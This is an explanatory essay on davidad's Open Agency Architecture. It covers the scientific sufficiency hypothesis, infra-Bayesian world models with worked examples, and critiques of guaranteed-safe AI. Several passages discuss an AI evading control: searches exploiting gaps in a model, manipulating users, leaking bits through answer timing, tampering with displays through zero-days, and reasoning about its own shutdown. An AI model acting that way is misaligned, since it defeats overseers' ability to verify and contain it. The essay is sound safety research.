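# Davidad's scientific sufficiency hypothesis: an infra-Bayesian world model for AI safety

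## What the scientific sufficiency hypothesis claims

The scientific sufficiency hypothesis claims that people could build a formal model of the world that is accurate enough to check a powerful AI's behaviour against, and that humans would still understand in the way they understand existing science. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, proposed it in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a short draft on an AI safety research forum. The draft outlines a plan for using very capable AI, and the hypothesis is one of four assumptions the plan needs.

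The plan aims to get work out of such an AI without having to trust it. Developers usually try to make the AI itself trustworthy, by training it on human ratings of its answers or by studying the inside of the network. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which davidad proofread, Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie trace the plan to doubts that training on ratings will be enough and that anyone will manage to reverse-engineer an arbitrary trained network. Davidad instead leaves the AI untrusted and controls its output. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he compared unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers put inside a vessel so that they can draw power from it. Any output released from containment needs a proof that it meets agreed safety criteria. If the criteria concern effects on the world, the proof needs a description of the world,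 and the hypothesis is that a good enough description is achievable.

### The plan around the hypothesis

Davidad called the plan the Open Agency Architecture, or OAA. Experts and AI assistants first write a world model, a formal description of the states a system can be in and how actions change them. Stakeholders agree on a specification, a formal statement of what must or must not happen, often a limit on the probability of harm. An AI then searches for a policy, a rule, usually a neural network, for choosing actions based on past observations. A model checker, an algorithm that proves properties of a system in every case the model allows, tries to show that the policy meets the specification. If it succeeds, people deploy the policy for a limited time, after which they can revise any of these steps and start again.

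Kolly and Segerie describe the components as mathematical types, where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. The world model consists of a function from S to O, which determines how much of each state an observer sees, and a transition rule, which maps a state and an action to an uncertain next state. A policy maps the history of actions and observations to a probability distribution over A. The checker must produce a certificate, which is a proof that the policy meets the requirements with a probability inside a stated interval.

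Davidad's precedent for separating modelling from planning is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans inside it. He noted that MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, so the separation need not reduce capability. But nobody trained MuZero's model to be readable, so davidad called his own hypothesis "more speculative".

The other three assumptions concern the limits, the proof and the deadline:

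- The deontic sufficiency hypothesis: there is a set of features of the model's possible histories, understandable to humans, such that keeping all of them near zero makes human survival very likely, and an AI could feasibly keep them there. Davidad's illustration, which Kolly and Segerie pass on, is that you can know your hearing is safe below 80 decibels without understanding music.

- The model-checking feasibility hypothesis: developers could train policies on which a verified checker can prove high-confidence bounds, and could do so soon enough to matter. Other AIs may guide the checker's search, but they can affect only its cost and never its correctness. By Kolly and Segerie's account the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, though for agents that learn by trial and error, checking still worked only in simple environments.

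- The time-bounded optimisation thesis: designers can put a deadline into training such that even a high-performing agent does not entrench itself beyond it. Davidad was "pretty confident" of this one. The deadline itself has moved about: the 2022 draft allows some decades for the top-level policy, and Kolly and Segerie suggest a week.

The limits and the proof both depend on the world model. The specification uses features of the model's histories, and the checker's bounds hold relative to the model. An error in the model can therefore make those bounds wrong for the real world, even if the proof is otherwise flawless.

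### Davidad's statement, December 2022

Davidad hypothesizes that it is feasible to train a "purely descriptive/predictive infra-Bayesian world-model" that captures "enough critical dynamics accurately enough to end the acute risk period". A group of humans must also fully understand this model, the way people understand existing science. The acute risk period is the time when somebody could cause a global catastrophe with AI and nothing reliably prevents it.

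"Purely descriptive" means that the model covers what the world is like and what would follow from an action, but contains no goals or judgments about whether the result is desirable. Davidad keeps preferences in a separate set of formal statements with its own record of edits. People update these statements when the descriptive model changes. Stakeholders who disagree about what is good could therefore use the same model, and the record is meant to show where they also disagree about the facts.

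"Infra-Bayesian" refers to a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed. It is relevant here because it handles Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty to which no single probability can reasonably be given. Suppose you are driving to the airport by a road you have used a hundred times. From experience, you can reasonably say that traffic holds you up one morning in ten. Today, however, a new toll system opens on that road, and nobody has seen it running. You might defend a range of "anywhere up to 30 percent" for the chance that it jams, but the evidence doesn't support an exact figure such as 4 percent. You might then leave early enough to be comfortable even if the chance were 30 percent. Davidad wants the world model to treat gaps in its own knowledge this way, using sets of probability distributions (credal sets) instead of single distributions.

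Davidad wants the model to include more Knightian uncertainty about human behaviour than about anything else. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), he proposed a high degree of it for human decisions. The "critical dynamics" therefore do not include a good forecast of what people will do. This leaves the modellers with much less to model, but a guarantee has to hold across a wide range of possible human behaviour.

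### Kolly and Segerie's restatement, April 2023

In Kolly and Segerie's version of the hypothesis, people will be able to create a simulation of the world precise enough that a policy verified inside it will also behave properly outside it. Since the model is a set of candidate worlds, the set has to be large enough that reality is "not too distant" from it. They also say the simulation must not require too much computing, because developers intend to train a policy on it. Davidad agreed with them that building it would be one of humanity's most significant science projects, but he expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

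The two versions differ on accuracy, computing requirements and human understanding. Davidad requires the model to be accurate enough to end the period of acute risk, and it may be wrong or vague about anything that doesn't affect that task. Kolly and Segerie require a transfer from model to reality without tying it to a particular task, which seems to be a stronger requirement. They also include computing requirements in the hypothesis, while davidad's sentence leaves them out. Human understanding is half of davidad's sentence, but Kolly and Segerie raise it later, as one of the difficulties.

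An old objection to the demand for transfer is that no formal model can prove anything about real effects, because the map is not the territory. Davidad once raised this objection against Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who has argued for provably beneficial AI. By the time of the OAA draft, davidad agreed with Russell that "good enough maps" are plausible, but thought they quite likely require an explicit treatment of Knightian uncertainty, which he did not find in Russell's published proposals.

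The world model is meant to settle questions such as whether one can prove that the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1 percent. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, davidad said that expecting it to simulate the future is a common misunderstanding. Such a proof may take far less computation than simulating the climate. However, his 2022 draft did include a "verified simulator" that would feed the policy pessimistic runs during training, so Kolly and Segerie's concern about the computing burden had a basis in his proposal.

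### Four parts that can fail separately

Taken together, the two statements contain four claims.

1. The model covers what matters. It has to include, or at least allow for, every mechanism by which a policy could bring about a catastrophe. Sets of distributions help with the unknowns that people can name. Kolly and Segerie concede that they do not help with facts nobody has thought of.

2. The bounds are tight enough to use. A model that allows for nearly everything will yield a result like "the probability of disaster lies between 0 and 1", which is true and worthless. One commenter who distilled the plan described the hope as a balance: enough ordinary probability that workable policies exist, and enough worst-case reasoning that a dangerous policy fails the test.

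3. The computation is affordable. Developers have to train a policy against the model, and a checker has to find proofs about it, before somebody else deploys a powerful AI with no proofs at all.

4. Humans understand the model. The standard is collective, as it is in science, where no one person commands both quantum chemistry and atmospheric dynamics. Davidad's comparison for reading formal descriptions at scale was Google's codebase, with billions of lines of code and, by his account, at least three human reviewers for each.

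Improving one of these can worsen another. Adding possibilities improves coverage but loosens the bounds. Davidad accepts that tighter bounds take more computing time. Any extra detail also gives people more to review.

The four also differ in whether anyone would notice a failure. Davidad wrote that if any of his hypotheses is false, this will come to light before deployment, so that the attempt ends as "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That seems right for tightness and computation, because if either fails, no adequate proof arrives and the policy stays contained. But a failure of coverage could go unnoticed, since a checker can produce a valid proof relative to a model that lacks some mechanism, and nothing in the proof will reveal the gap. Reviewers can also approve formulas they have misread. The draft includes a partial safeguard, AI services that search for histories which the model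 permits but humans would find very surprising. This should expose a model that allows absurdities, but it is less likely to expose one that omits something no reviewer was expecting.

### Why davidad thought this easier than reading a network

Davidad argued for the hypothesis by comparing it with the alternative of eliciting latent knowledge, which means extracting what a trained network has learned about the world, including things its overseers cannot check. He found scientific sufficiency "much more plausible".

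Part of the reason is the size of neural networks. A forum reader had argued that a useful network will always be larger than anyone's understanding of it, and Davidad's answer was to route the learning through people. Let L stand for what the machine learns, H for what humans understand and W for large effects on the world. A network trained end to end acts through a direct map e: L → W. Davidad wants to build e from two steps, f: L → H and then g: H → W, so that learned information affects the world only through something humans understand. The designers discard whatever in L does not fit into H. He thought this was feasible for world models but not for policies. In Go, for example, the rules are short, but the best play is beyond any human. The policy can stay opaque because a model checker works on the entire network without a person having to understand it.

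Discarding the part that does not fit is harmless only if that part does not affect safety, or if the model's stated uncertainty is wide enough to account for it. The factorisation therefore avoids having to interpret a neural network, but makes coverage and tightness harder to achieve.

His other reason, given in *A list of core AI safety problems*, is that scientific principles are vastly simpler than engineering blueprints, so a team that could never check a superintelligent plan might still check the concepts and requirements that a machine uses to check it. Three years later he gave the example of a graphics chip, which has billions of components, while the best scientific theories remain short. This argument is most persuasive for physics and chemistry. Kolly and Segerie found it unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to include, and short laws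 do not supply those details by themselves.

The same distinction comes up in a comment exchange on the 2022 draft. An objector argued that the central problem of AI safety is building a system that gains a great deal of understanding you don't already have, in whatever domains an impressive task requires, without killing you. The objector guessed that in OAA this would have to happen during modelling, so the dangerous part would come at the very start. The replier answered that modelling would be "mostly consolidating science that's already understood", plus some patching where an AI could deduce that the real dynamics must differ from the best current theory. The replier suspected that few such holes exist, since known data mostly don't settle the open questions in physics. On this view, much-faster-than-human ingenuity would come later, in engineering, when the search for a policy begins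 and there is already a model to check the results against. This answer depends heavily on the intuition about holes, which no one in the thread tests. The replier also concedes that unaided humans would find it hard to formalise even the science they already have, so modelling would involve fairly capable AI even if there are few holes.

### Who believes it

Davidad put the chance of the whole architecture working in time at about 30 percent and considered the framework for composing world models the hard part. In 2026 he still thought the approach was technically feasible but no longer expected governments and companies to coordinate on it. Kolly and Segerie are interested but doubtful. They call the plan "crazy" but consider a project of this scale possible, and they want researchers to test the mathematical framework and a small computed example before going much further. A reviewer of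 their post rejects the hypothesis because of the cost and computation involved, and finds it very implausible that a good enough simulation is as easy as building the Large Hadron Collider. People trained in infra-Bayesianism question whether anyone has put the mathematics to clear use. One who had studied it under Kosoy for half a year could not work out what a proposed "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" demonstration was supposed to be, and reported that Kosoy could not guess either.

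## The case for a world model built from sets of probabilities

Every formal model of the world is wrong somewhere. If a policy is checked against a single probability distribution, the people who deploy it have to hope that the distribution is close enough to reality. A proof about a set of distributions holds as long as one of those distributions matches reality.

Exact probabilities are riskier here than in ordinary engineering because a powerful search will exploit their errors. A commenter on davidad's draft wrote that whatever finds the policy puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem. A search that tries thousands of policies against one distribution selects the ones that look best, and some of those look good only because the model understates their risk. Such a policy fails the check if the model uses a set of distributions and some of them reveal the risk.

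With sets, modellers also don't have to weigh rival theories against each other. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a series of market prices. An analyst can apply the Black-Scholes model, a standard model of how prices fluctuate, but must also allow for a crash to which nobody can assign a probability. A set can include both, so the analyst doesn't have to invent a weight for the crash. In *Safeguarded AI*, Davidad, writing as Dalrymple (2024), later gave a more basic reason for using sets, which is that some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure, not even one that would define "all equally likely".

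### Worst-case expectation

Let f assign a value to each outcome, and let E_p[f] be the average of f under the distribution p. For a credal set C, the worst-case expectation is the lowest such average:

E_C[f] = min over p in C of E_p[f]

A credal set is closed, meaning it includes its boundary, so the minimum exists when there are finitely many outcomes. It is also convex, meaning it contains every mixture of any two distributions in it. Adding the mixtures does not change the worst case, because the average under a mixture lies between the averages under the distributions it combines. If f measures harm instead of benefit, the worst case is the maximum.

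Davidad's transition rule maps a state and an action to a credal set of distributions over next states, whereas an ordinary rule maps them to a single distribution. Choosing one distribution from each set gives an ordinary model, so the rule represents every model that these choices can produce. This is why davidad called an infra-Bayesian world model "really a large class of world models". A policy meets a 10 percent limit on the probability of harm only if that probability is at or below 10 percent in every model in the class.

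Take a small electricity grid. Each hour a storm arrives with probability s, which is somewhere between 0.01 and 0.05. Under policy A, a storm causes an outage with probability q, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4, and nothing else causes outages. The risk in a single hour is sq, and over ten independent hours the risk of at least one outage is 1 − (1 − sq)^10:

- with both probabilities at their lowest, 1 − 0.998^10, or about 2.0 percent
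- with both at their highest, 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18.3 percent
- with both at their midpoints, 1 − 0.991^10, or about 8.6 percent.

Policy A therefore passes a 10 percent limit in the midpoint model but fails it under the credal set. It passes because the midpoint model is more precise than the evidence, which supports 8.6 percent no better than 18 percent. Adding a second layer of probability doesn't help. If you draw s and q afresh each hour, independently and uniformly from their ranges, the answer is again 8.6 percent, because the uniform draws replace "we don't know" with "all values are equally likely", and nobody has evidence for that claim about storms.

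A policy can fail the check without being dangerous. A's real risk may be 2 percent, in which case the operators have given up a good policy because they knew too little. They may still have an alternative, such as a policy B that disconnects exposed lines as the wind rises, so that a storm causes an outage with probability at most 0.05. B's highest ten-hour risk is 1 − 0.9975^10, or about 2.5 percent, so it passes.

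A checker can work backwards from the last hour and keep only the worst value at each step. For policy A, that means raising 0.98, the lowest chance of getting through an hour, to the tenth power. If the checker went through the models one at a time, it would have over a million combinations to check for ten hours, even using only the extreme values of s and q, which give four combinations per hour.

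### How wide the set can be

Now suppose the modellers know nothing about storms, so s can be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case is a storm every hour, and even policy B fails, with a risk of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40.1 percent. Widening a credal set can never lower the worst-case risk, because the wider set still contains the old worst case. The set has to be wide enough to include reality but narrow enough for some useful policy to pass.

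How wide the range of probabilities can be depends on the policy. To show that A meets the 10 percent limit, the modellers would have to show that the hourly chance of a storm is at most about 2.6 percent. For B, they only have to show that it is at most about 21 percent, which takes much less meteorology. They can leave anything that doesn't affect outages uncertain, such as how much rain a storm brings. The best reason for thinking that the balance is achievable seems to be that the search can favour policies whose safety doesn't depend on what people don't know. Similarly, davidad's wish to leave human decisions very uncertain can be met only for policies that remain safe across most of what people might do.

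The commenter who described this balance, apparently Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that much of the plan depends on it. His test case was to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, with no other large effect on the world. For every dangerous policy, the credal set must contain a model that shows the danger at the level of strawberries and plates, where the specification applies. But if the model assigned no probabilities to the random thermal motion of molecules, a policy would have to work for every possible motion, however unlikely, and no policy could.

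In a comment on davidad's draft, he wrote that this is "where a bunch of the work is being done". He added that if the idea works, a much smaller example should show it, probably one where the only policies that pass do a new, milder kind of optimisation. Davidad agreed that this should be possible and, according to the commenter, had it on his list of things to demonstrate. The grid example can't replace that demonstration, because its author names the only hazard in advance and nothing in it is trying to get a bad policy through.

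### What infra-Bayesianism adds

The idea of using sets of probabilities is much older than AI safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* says such models have "a long pedigree", and davidad lists Choquet, Dempster and Shafer, and Williams among the people who found variants of the idea before Kosoy and Appel. Kosoy and Appel's version, infra-Bayesianism, is about agents that learn and act over time. nLab, an online mathematics wiki, describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning for the "nonrealizable" setting, where the true distribution need not be among the hypotheses the agent considers.

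An AI acting in the real world is always in that setting, because the world contains the AI itself and possibly other systems at least as complex, so the AI cannot hold an exact model of it. It may still learn that the world has some useful property. In a stream of bits, for example, it could learn that every second bit is 0 without predicting the others. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all distributions with that property, and an agent that plans for the worst member of the set is guaranteed a minimum expected utility.

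The obvious way to learn from evidence, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, discards information about how well each one predicted that evidence. Suppose one distribution gave an observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. After separate updates the two count equally, even though the first gave the observation fifty times the probability.

Separate updating can also make an agent abandon its own plan. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), explain this with a coin game; the names are those under which Appel and Kosoy posted. You see the result of a fair coin toss and then say "heads" or "tails". You are in one of two environments and have no probability for which. In the first, COPY, you get 1 if you name the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, REVERSE HEADS, you get 0.5 after tails whatever you say.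 After heads, you get 1 for saying "tails" and almost nothing for saying "heads". In the original the last reward is 0, but setting it to 0.1 makes the failure easier to see. The expected rewards of the two plans that matter are:

| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Before the toss, you should plan to say "tails" however the coin lands. Then the coin comes up heads. Both environments gave heads a probability of one half, so updating each one separately rules out neither. Saying "heads" would now earn 1 or 0.1, and saying "tails" 0 or 1. The worst case is 0.1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so you say "heads". If you reason like this whenever heads comes up, you are following the second plan, whose worst case is 0.3 instead of the first plan's 0.5.

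The mistake is to ignore the branch where the coin lands tails. The plan earns more there in COPY than in REVERSE HEADS, so REVERSE HEADS is the environment where you need the reward after heads. Kosoy and Appel's rule therefore keeps a pair (m, b) for each member of the set. The first part, m, is the distribution restricted to outcomes consistent with the observation. It is not rescaled to sum to 1, so its total still reflects how well the distribution predicted the observation. The second part, b, is the expected utility from the branches that did not happen.

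After heads, m has a total weight of 0.5 in both environments. Given the plan to say "tails" after tails, b is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 in COPY and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are 0.3 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the toss, so you stick to the plan. Diffractor and Vanessa call this property dynamic consistency. A final rescaling brings the totals back to a standard size without changing the ranking.

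Davidad wants the world model to be purely descriptive, but beliefs updated in this way no longer are, because the number b depends on the agent's utility function and on what it planned to do elsewhere. A checker that evaluates a complete policy from the start avoids this problem because it never has to update, so it can use a plain credal set that contains no goals. The update rule matters more for a system that makes new plans as evidence arrives. Davidad's draft calls for an infra-Bayesian way to combine sensor readings once the policy is running, but it doesn't explain how that would work.

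### Credal sets without the physicalism

In a footnote, davidad explained that by "infra-Bayesian" he mostly meant credal sets, which he described as a conservative extension of ordinary probability theory. Kosoy and Appel's infradistributions, which include the extra term b, are more general than he needed. Their later theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, goes even further, and he rejected it for this purpose.

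The interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) discusses the theory as a way to approach naturalised induction, the problem of how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of. Most theories of learning separate the agent from everything else with a Cartesian boundary. Observations cross the boundary in one direction and actions in the other, and "bridge rules" connect states of the physical world to what the agent observes. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to work without this boundary. The agent considers hypotheses about the physical world and about which computations are running in it, including its own. According to davidad, the theory also expresses everything desirable as computations that are valuable in themselves.

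Davidad found this philosophically promising and thought an ambitious long-term solution to alignment would probably need something like it. His own plan is a stopgap meant to prevent catastrophe while people work on the philosophy. He expected policies based on physicalism to fail the plan's conservative safety requirements because of "unscoped consequentialism and situated awareness". That is, they would pursue outcomes without being confined to a task, and they would reason about their own place in the world, presumably including the people able to switch them off. He also thought physicalism would probably need more computation than a stated boundary with bridge rules.

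The choice fits the aim of an AI with a narrow job, but the boundary is itself an assumption. Real computers give off heat, draw power and can have security flaws, so the policy's hardware may affect the world in ways that the model does not count as actions. A proof about the policy's actions would not cover those effects.

### Chaining uncertain steps

A world model has to combine thousands of uncertain steps. Davidad argued that convex sets of probability distributions are the standard way to do this because they form a monad, a structure from category theory with two operations. One expresses a definite state in the same form as an uncertain one. The other flattens uncertainty about uncertainty into a single layer, so the result of one uncertain step can serve as input to the next.

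*Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination* (Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli, 2020) gives the exact rules. A definite state x becomes a set containing one distribution, which puts all its probability on x. To chain two steps, you first pick a distribution from the first step's set. For each state it can lead to, you pick a distribution from that state's set, then average these distributions, weighted by the first distribution's probabilities. The result is the set of all distributions you can get this way.

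On the grid under policy A, an outage occurs in the first hour with some probability p₁ between 0.002 and 0.02. If none occurs, one occurs in the second hour with probability p₂ from the same range. The combined risk is p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂, which lies between about 0.4 and 4.0 percent. Repeating the calculation over ten hours gives the earlier limits of 2.0 and 18.3 percent. The monad laws also guarantee that the hours can be grouped in any way. One team can work out the first five hours and another the last five, and joining their results gives the same answer as going hour by hour. A world model written by many groups of specialists needs this property.

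Mio and colleagues also give equations for deciding when two descriptions of a process are equivalent. Under one of them, a coin flip between x and an open choice of y or z is equivalent to an open choice between two coin flips, one between x and y and the other between x and z. Modellers can use these equations to replace a complicated part of a model with a simpler equivalent.

A process may fail to produce a next state, for example because a program crashes or runs forever. Sub-probabilities allow for this by letting the total be less than 1. If a step leads to one state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.2, the missing 0.1 is the chance of no next state. The obvious way to add sub-probabilities to the monad imposes what Mio and colleagues call the black-hole axiom, which treats a process with any chance of having no next state, even 1 percent, as equal to one that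 is certain to have none. They therefore construct a second version without the axiom.

The second version is close to what davidad wanted. In the research projects that Kolly and Segerie list, states of knowledge are convex sets of sub-probabilities that are also "down-closed", meaning that a set containing a sub-probability also contains every smaller one. Dalrymple notes that Kosoy and Appel had found much the same structure independently. Such a set always includes the process that delivers nothing, so the minimum probability it guarantees for any good outcome is zero. The model can therefore be used to prove an upper limit on the probability of an outage, if "outage" is one of its states, but not to prove that the power stays on with probability at least 90 percent. This suits a plan whose specifications mostly limit harm.

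Chaining can also make the set wider than the modellers intended. Suppose you toss a coin of unknown bias twice. If the bias b stays the same, the chance that the two results differ is 2b(1 − b), which is at most 50 percent. But the chaining rule lets you pick a new distribution at every step, so the bias can change between tosses and the chance can reach 100 percent. The storm limits avoid this problem only because the worst storm probability is the same every hour. Modellers can prevent the extra width by including the bias in the state and keeping it fixed, but then the checker has more states to work through.

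## Objections about coverage, computation and human understanding

The grid example has one hazard and few enough states to work through by hand. Critics of the hypothesis mostly doubt that anyone can extend it to a model that covers what a powerful AI could do.

### How much of the world to model

Kolly and Segerie think a precise enough model might need a large portion of all human knowledge. They say modellers can ignore the physics beneath quantum chemistry, but each scale above it needs its own theory. No computer could simulate even one room molecule by molecule, so the model has to change resolution. For example, if a robot in a room is running a chemistry experiment, the model needs the laws of chemistry to rule out an explosion, but otherwise it can usually leave out the microscopic level.

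The plan also involves going through about two million scientific papers, only a handful of which contain crucial information. Kolly and Segerie call this only a bit harder than programming *Microsoft Flight Simulator* or *The Sims*, which they expect AI to do rapidly at some point. Davidad's estimate that the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider is not absurd as a budget for reading, since the roughly five billion dollars spent building the collider would come to $2,500 per paper. But papers seldom record the present state of a particular harbour or power station. Looking right to its players is also enough for a game but not for a world model, which has to withstand a search that finds its errors. The cost estimate seems to depend on how much the modellers can leave out.

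The argument for leaving things out of the model is that any policy that passes the check will be cautious. Nobody needs a unified theory of physics to stop an AI from interfering with experiments at CERN, because the checker can reject every policy that might interfere with them. This works only if the model specifies where its predictions stop being reliable. Modellers can do this easily for a collider by naming an energy above which they guarantee nothing. It is harder for ordinary-looking actions with poorly understood effects, such as releasing a new compound.

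A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post, who had years of experience with quantum chemistry simulation, objected to the claim that "only" quantum chemistry and higher levels need modelling. The commenter said that chemists couldn't reliably predict from quantum simulations whether a material would be a superconductor, and that simulating the quantum behaviour of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide took days on hundreds of processor cores. The commenter also worried that an AI could design nanomachines that rely on a small force the usual approximations miss. If the modellers state their approximation error accurately, such a design fails the check, and people stay safe but go without the nanomachines. If they underestimate the error, the design can pass.

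Caution can also make an AI less useful. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, a page of his forum comments, davidad says that if the plan fails, the most likely result is an AI that does nothing. A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post, apparently Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, finds it quite implausible that anyone could prove the safety of a superhumanly efficient factory that makes robots. Yet the reviewer thinks running such a factory is about the least an AI must do to be useful.

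The reviewer also endorses another commenter's objection about computers. A guarantee that your screen shows which program is running would have to rule out an AI tampering with the display through a zero-day, a security flaw that the defenders don't know about. If this takes formally verified hardware and software throughout, and these cost much more than ordinary computers, then the comparison with the collider fails on this item alone. Someone replied that the checker could reject any action that *might* exploit a flaw, so that training would favour simple, easily verified actions. The commenter agreed that bounds on actions seemed easier to get than bounds on whole systems, but doubted that formal methods could soon provide them for an AI doing useful work.

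Davidad's example of a feasible task is building robots that install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only from a highly structured script. This task looks possible to specify. But davidad adds that such tasks may not be enough to end the acute risk period, and his version of the hypothesis requires a model good enough to end it. A model for solar panels could well cost less than a collider, but his draft doesn't list what the larger model would contain, so its cost is hard to estimate.

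### Hazards nobody wrote down

A credal set contains distributions over a list of outcomes, and people write the list. If they know of a hazard but not its probability, they can allow any value from 0 to 1. But no distribution in the set assigns a probability to a hazard that isn't on the list, however wide the set is.

In the grid example, policy B met the 10 percent limit, with a worst-case risk of about 2.5 percent over ten hours. Suppose solar flares, which the modellers have never heard of, can also cause an outage, with a probability of up to 1 percent an hour. The correct worst case is then 1 − (0.9975 × 0.99)^10, or about 11.8 percent, so B should have failed, even though the proof that it passed contains no mistake.

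Modellers can add an outcome called "something else" and cap its probability. B still passes if the probability of an outage from all unlisted causes combined is at most about 0.8 percent an hour. A grid operator might be able to support that cap with decades of outage records. But such records are a poor guide to actions that nobody has taken before, chosen by a search that exploits gaps.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, illustrates the gap between model and world with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to guarantee that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. They could not guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that the transistors in the lander's computer would work. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software and programming failures make up about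 20 percent of the risk to Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80 percent of the risk.

Dickson's harder case is proving that a DNA synthesis machine can't make anything harmful. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require a physical simulation of all the body's roughly 36 trillion cells over years. In 2022, a state-of-the-art simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

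Nora Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers that safety doesn't require this precision. "Guaranteed safe AI" is the name that Ammann, davidad and others gave in 2024 to a family of approaches built, like OAA, from a world model, a specification and a verifier. These approaches need a sound overapproximation, a model whose claims are all true even if many are vague. In Ammann's example, modellers show that a virus can't infect humans by checking that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. Each check involves a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

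Ammann's reply avoids the need for a whole-body simulation, but a proof about how viruses enter cells does not cover every route to harm. Dickson had also mentioned that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into a human cell's DNA.

Steve Omohundro, who proposed provably safe DNA machines with Max Tegmark, commented under Ammann's post that they never wanted a machine to judge whether DNA sequences are safe. A biosafety board, for example, would approve a list of safe sequences, and the machine would provably refuse all others. This works wherever a list of permitted actions is enough, but the board still has to determine which sequences are safe.

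Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, objects more generally in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann counters that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least explicit, so others can audit them. That seems right, though an audit is more likely to find false assumptions than missing ones.

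Ammann's second line of defence is a monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a more conservative controller when they disagree. In one such design, the checker only has to prove, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup controller could still bring the system to safety. A monitor can catch an unlisted hazard only if signs of it appear before the damage. Hatfield-Dodds, who called the agenda "vaporware" in a comment on Ammann's post, thought monitoring was an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. But monitoring is useful even then, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor tests.

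People may be the hardest thing for the world model to cover. Davidad would have the model treat their decisions as very uncertain, but Wei Dai, in an exchange with davidad, could not see how this would keep an AI from influencing people while still letting it do its job. Anything the AI does will have butterfly effects, so the checker has to allow those and still forbid propaganda. Ammann concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do.

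One partial answer is to limit what the AI can communicate. If the checker demands proof that a solution is the only correct one, the AI can convey at most one bit, by giving the solution or declining to. A commenter on Ammann's post extended this with a crude model of human psychology, which assumes that no message shorter than N bits can manipulate anyone. Users would therefore stop after N uses. Nobody knows a good value for N, and the AI might leak further bits by answering some questions faster than others.

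*Gaia Network* (2023) proposes a network of models as an alternative to a single, fully formal world model. Whoever knows a farm or a business best publishes a model of it. Several models of the same thing can compete, and users choose the one that predicts best for them. Each model stays connected to the system it describes, so errors show up quickly. The models can use ordinary probabilities now and switch to infra-Bayesian ones once the software exists. A demonstration from the first half of 2023 dealt with land use and agriculture. The network should improve coverage of whatever goes wrong often. But because it learns from its errors, it would correct its model of a catastrophe only after one had happened, and it offers no proof before deployment.

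### Computing the worst case

Even with a complete list of hazards, someone has to compute the worst case. This is manageable if the distribution in each state can be chosen independently of the others. The checker can then work backwards from the last step, as on the grid:

V_t(s) = max over a of min over p in C(s, a) of E_p[V_{t+1}]

Here V_t(s) is the highest probability of avoiding harm that any policy can guarantee from state s at time t, and C(s, a) is the credal set for taking action a in that state. To check a fixed policy, the checker uses the policy's action instead of maximizing over actions. Models with this independence are called rectangular robust Markov decision processes, and the computation needed to check them grows moderately with the number of states.

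The independence fails when one unknown fact matters in several states. Suppose there are 30 unknown yes-or-no facts and 100 equally likely scenarios. Each scenario depends on three of the facts and ends in harm if at least one of them has the value that is harmful in that scenario. The worst case is the combination of values that leads to harm in the most scenarios. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all large cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Thirty facts have about a billion possible combinations, and 300 facts have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

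The checker could instead let the facts differ from one scenario to the next. This makes the calculation trivial, but every scenario now ends in harm, so the upper bound is 100 percent. The result is sound but may be useless, as with the coin whose bias could change between tosses.

Rectangular models can also become too large to store. A system of ten parts with ten states each has ten billion joint states. Storing one eight-byte number for each joint state takes 80 gigabytes, and with twenty parts it takes 800 million terabytes. If the parts never affected each other, ten tables with 100 entries in total would be enough for the ten-part system. Real parts often interact with only a few neighbours, so a model that records which parts affect which can be far smaller than the full table.

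Davidad doesn't expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. He thinks the search for proofs will need powerful AI heuristics, and that these will need a good framework for composing models. The checker also has to divide continuous quantities such as temperature into finitely many ranges. Davidad maintains that it can still reach sound probability bounds in finite time, but concedes that they might not be tight enough.

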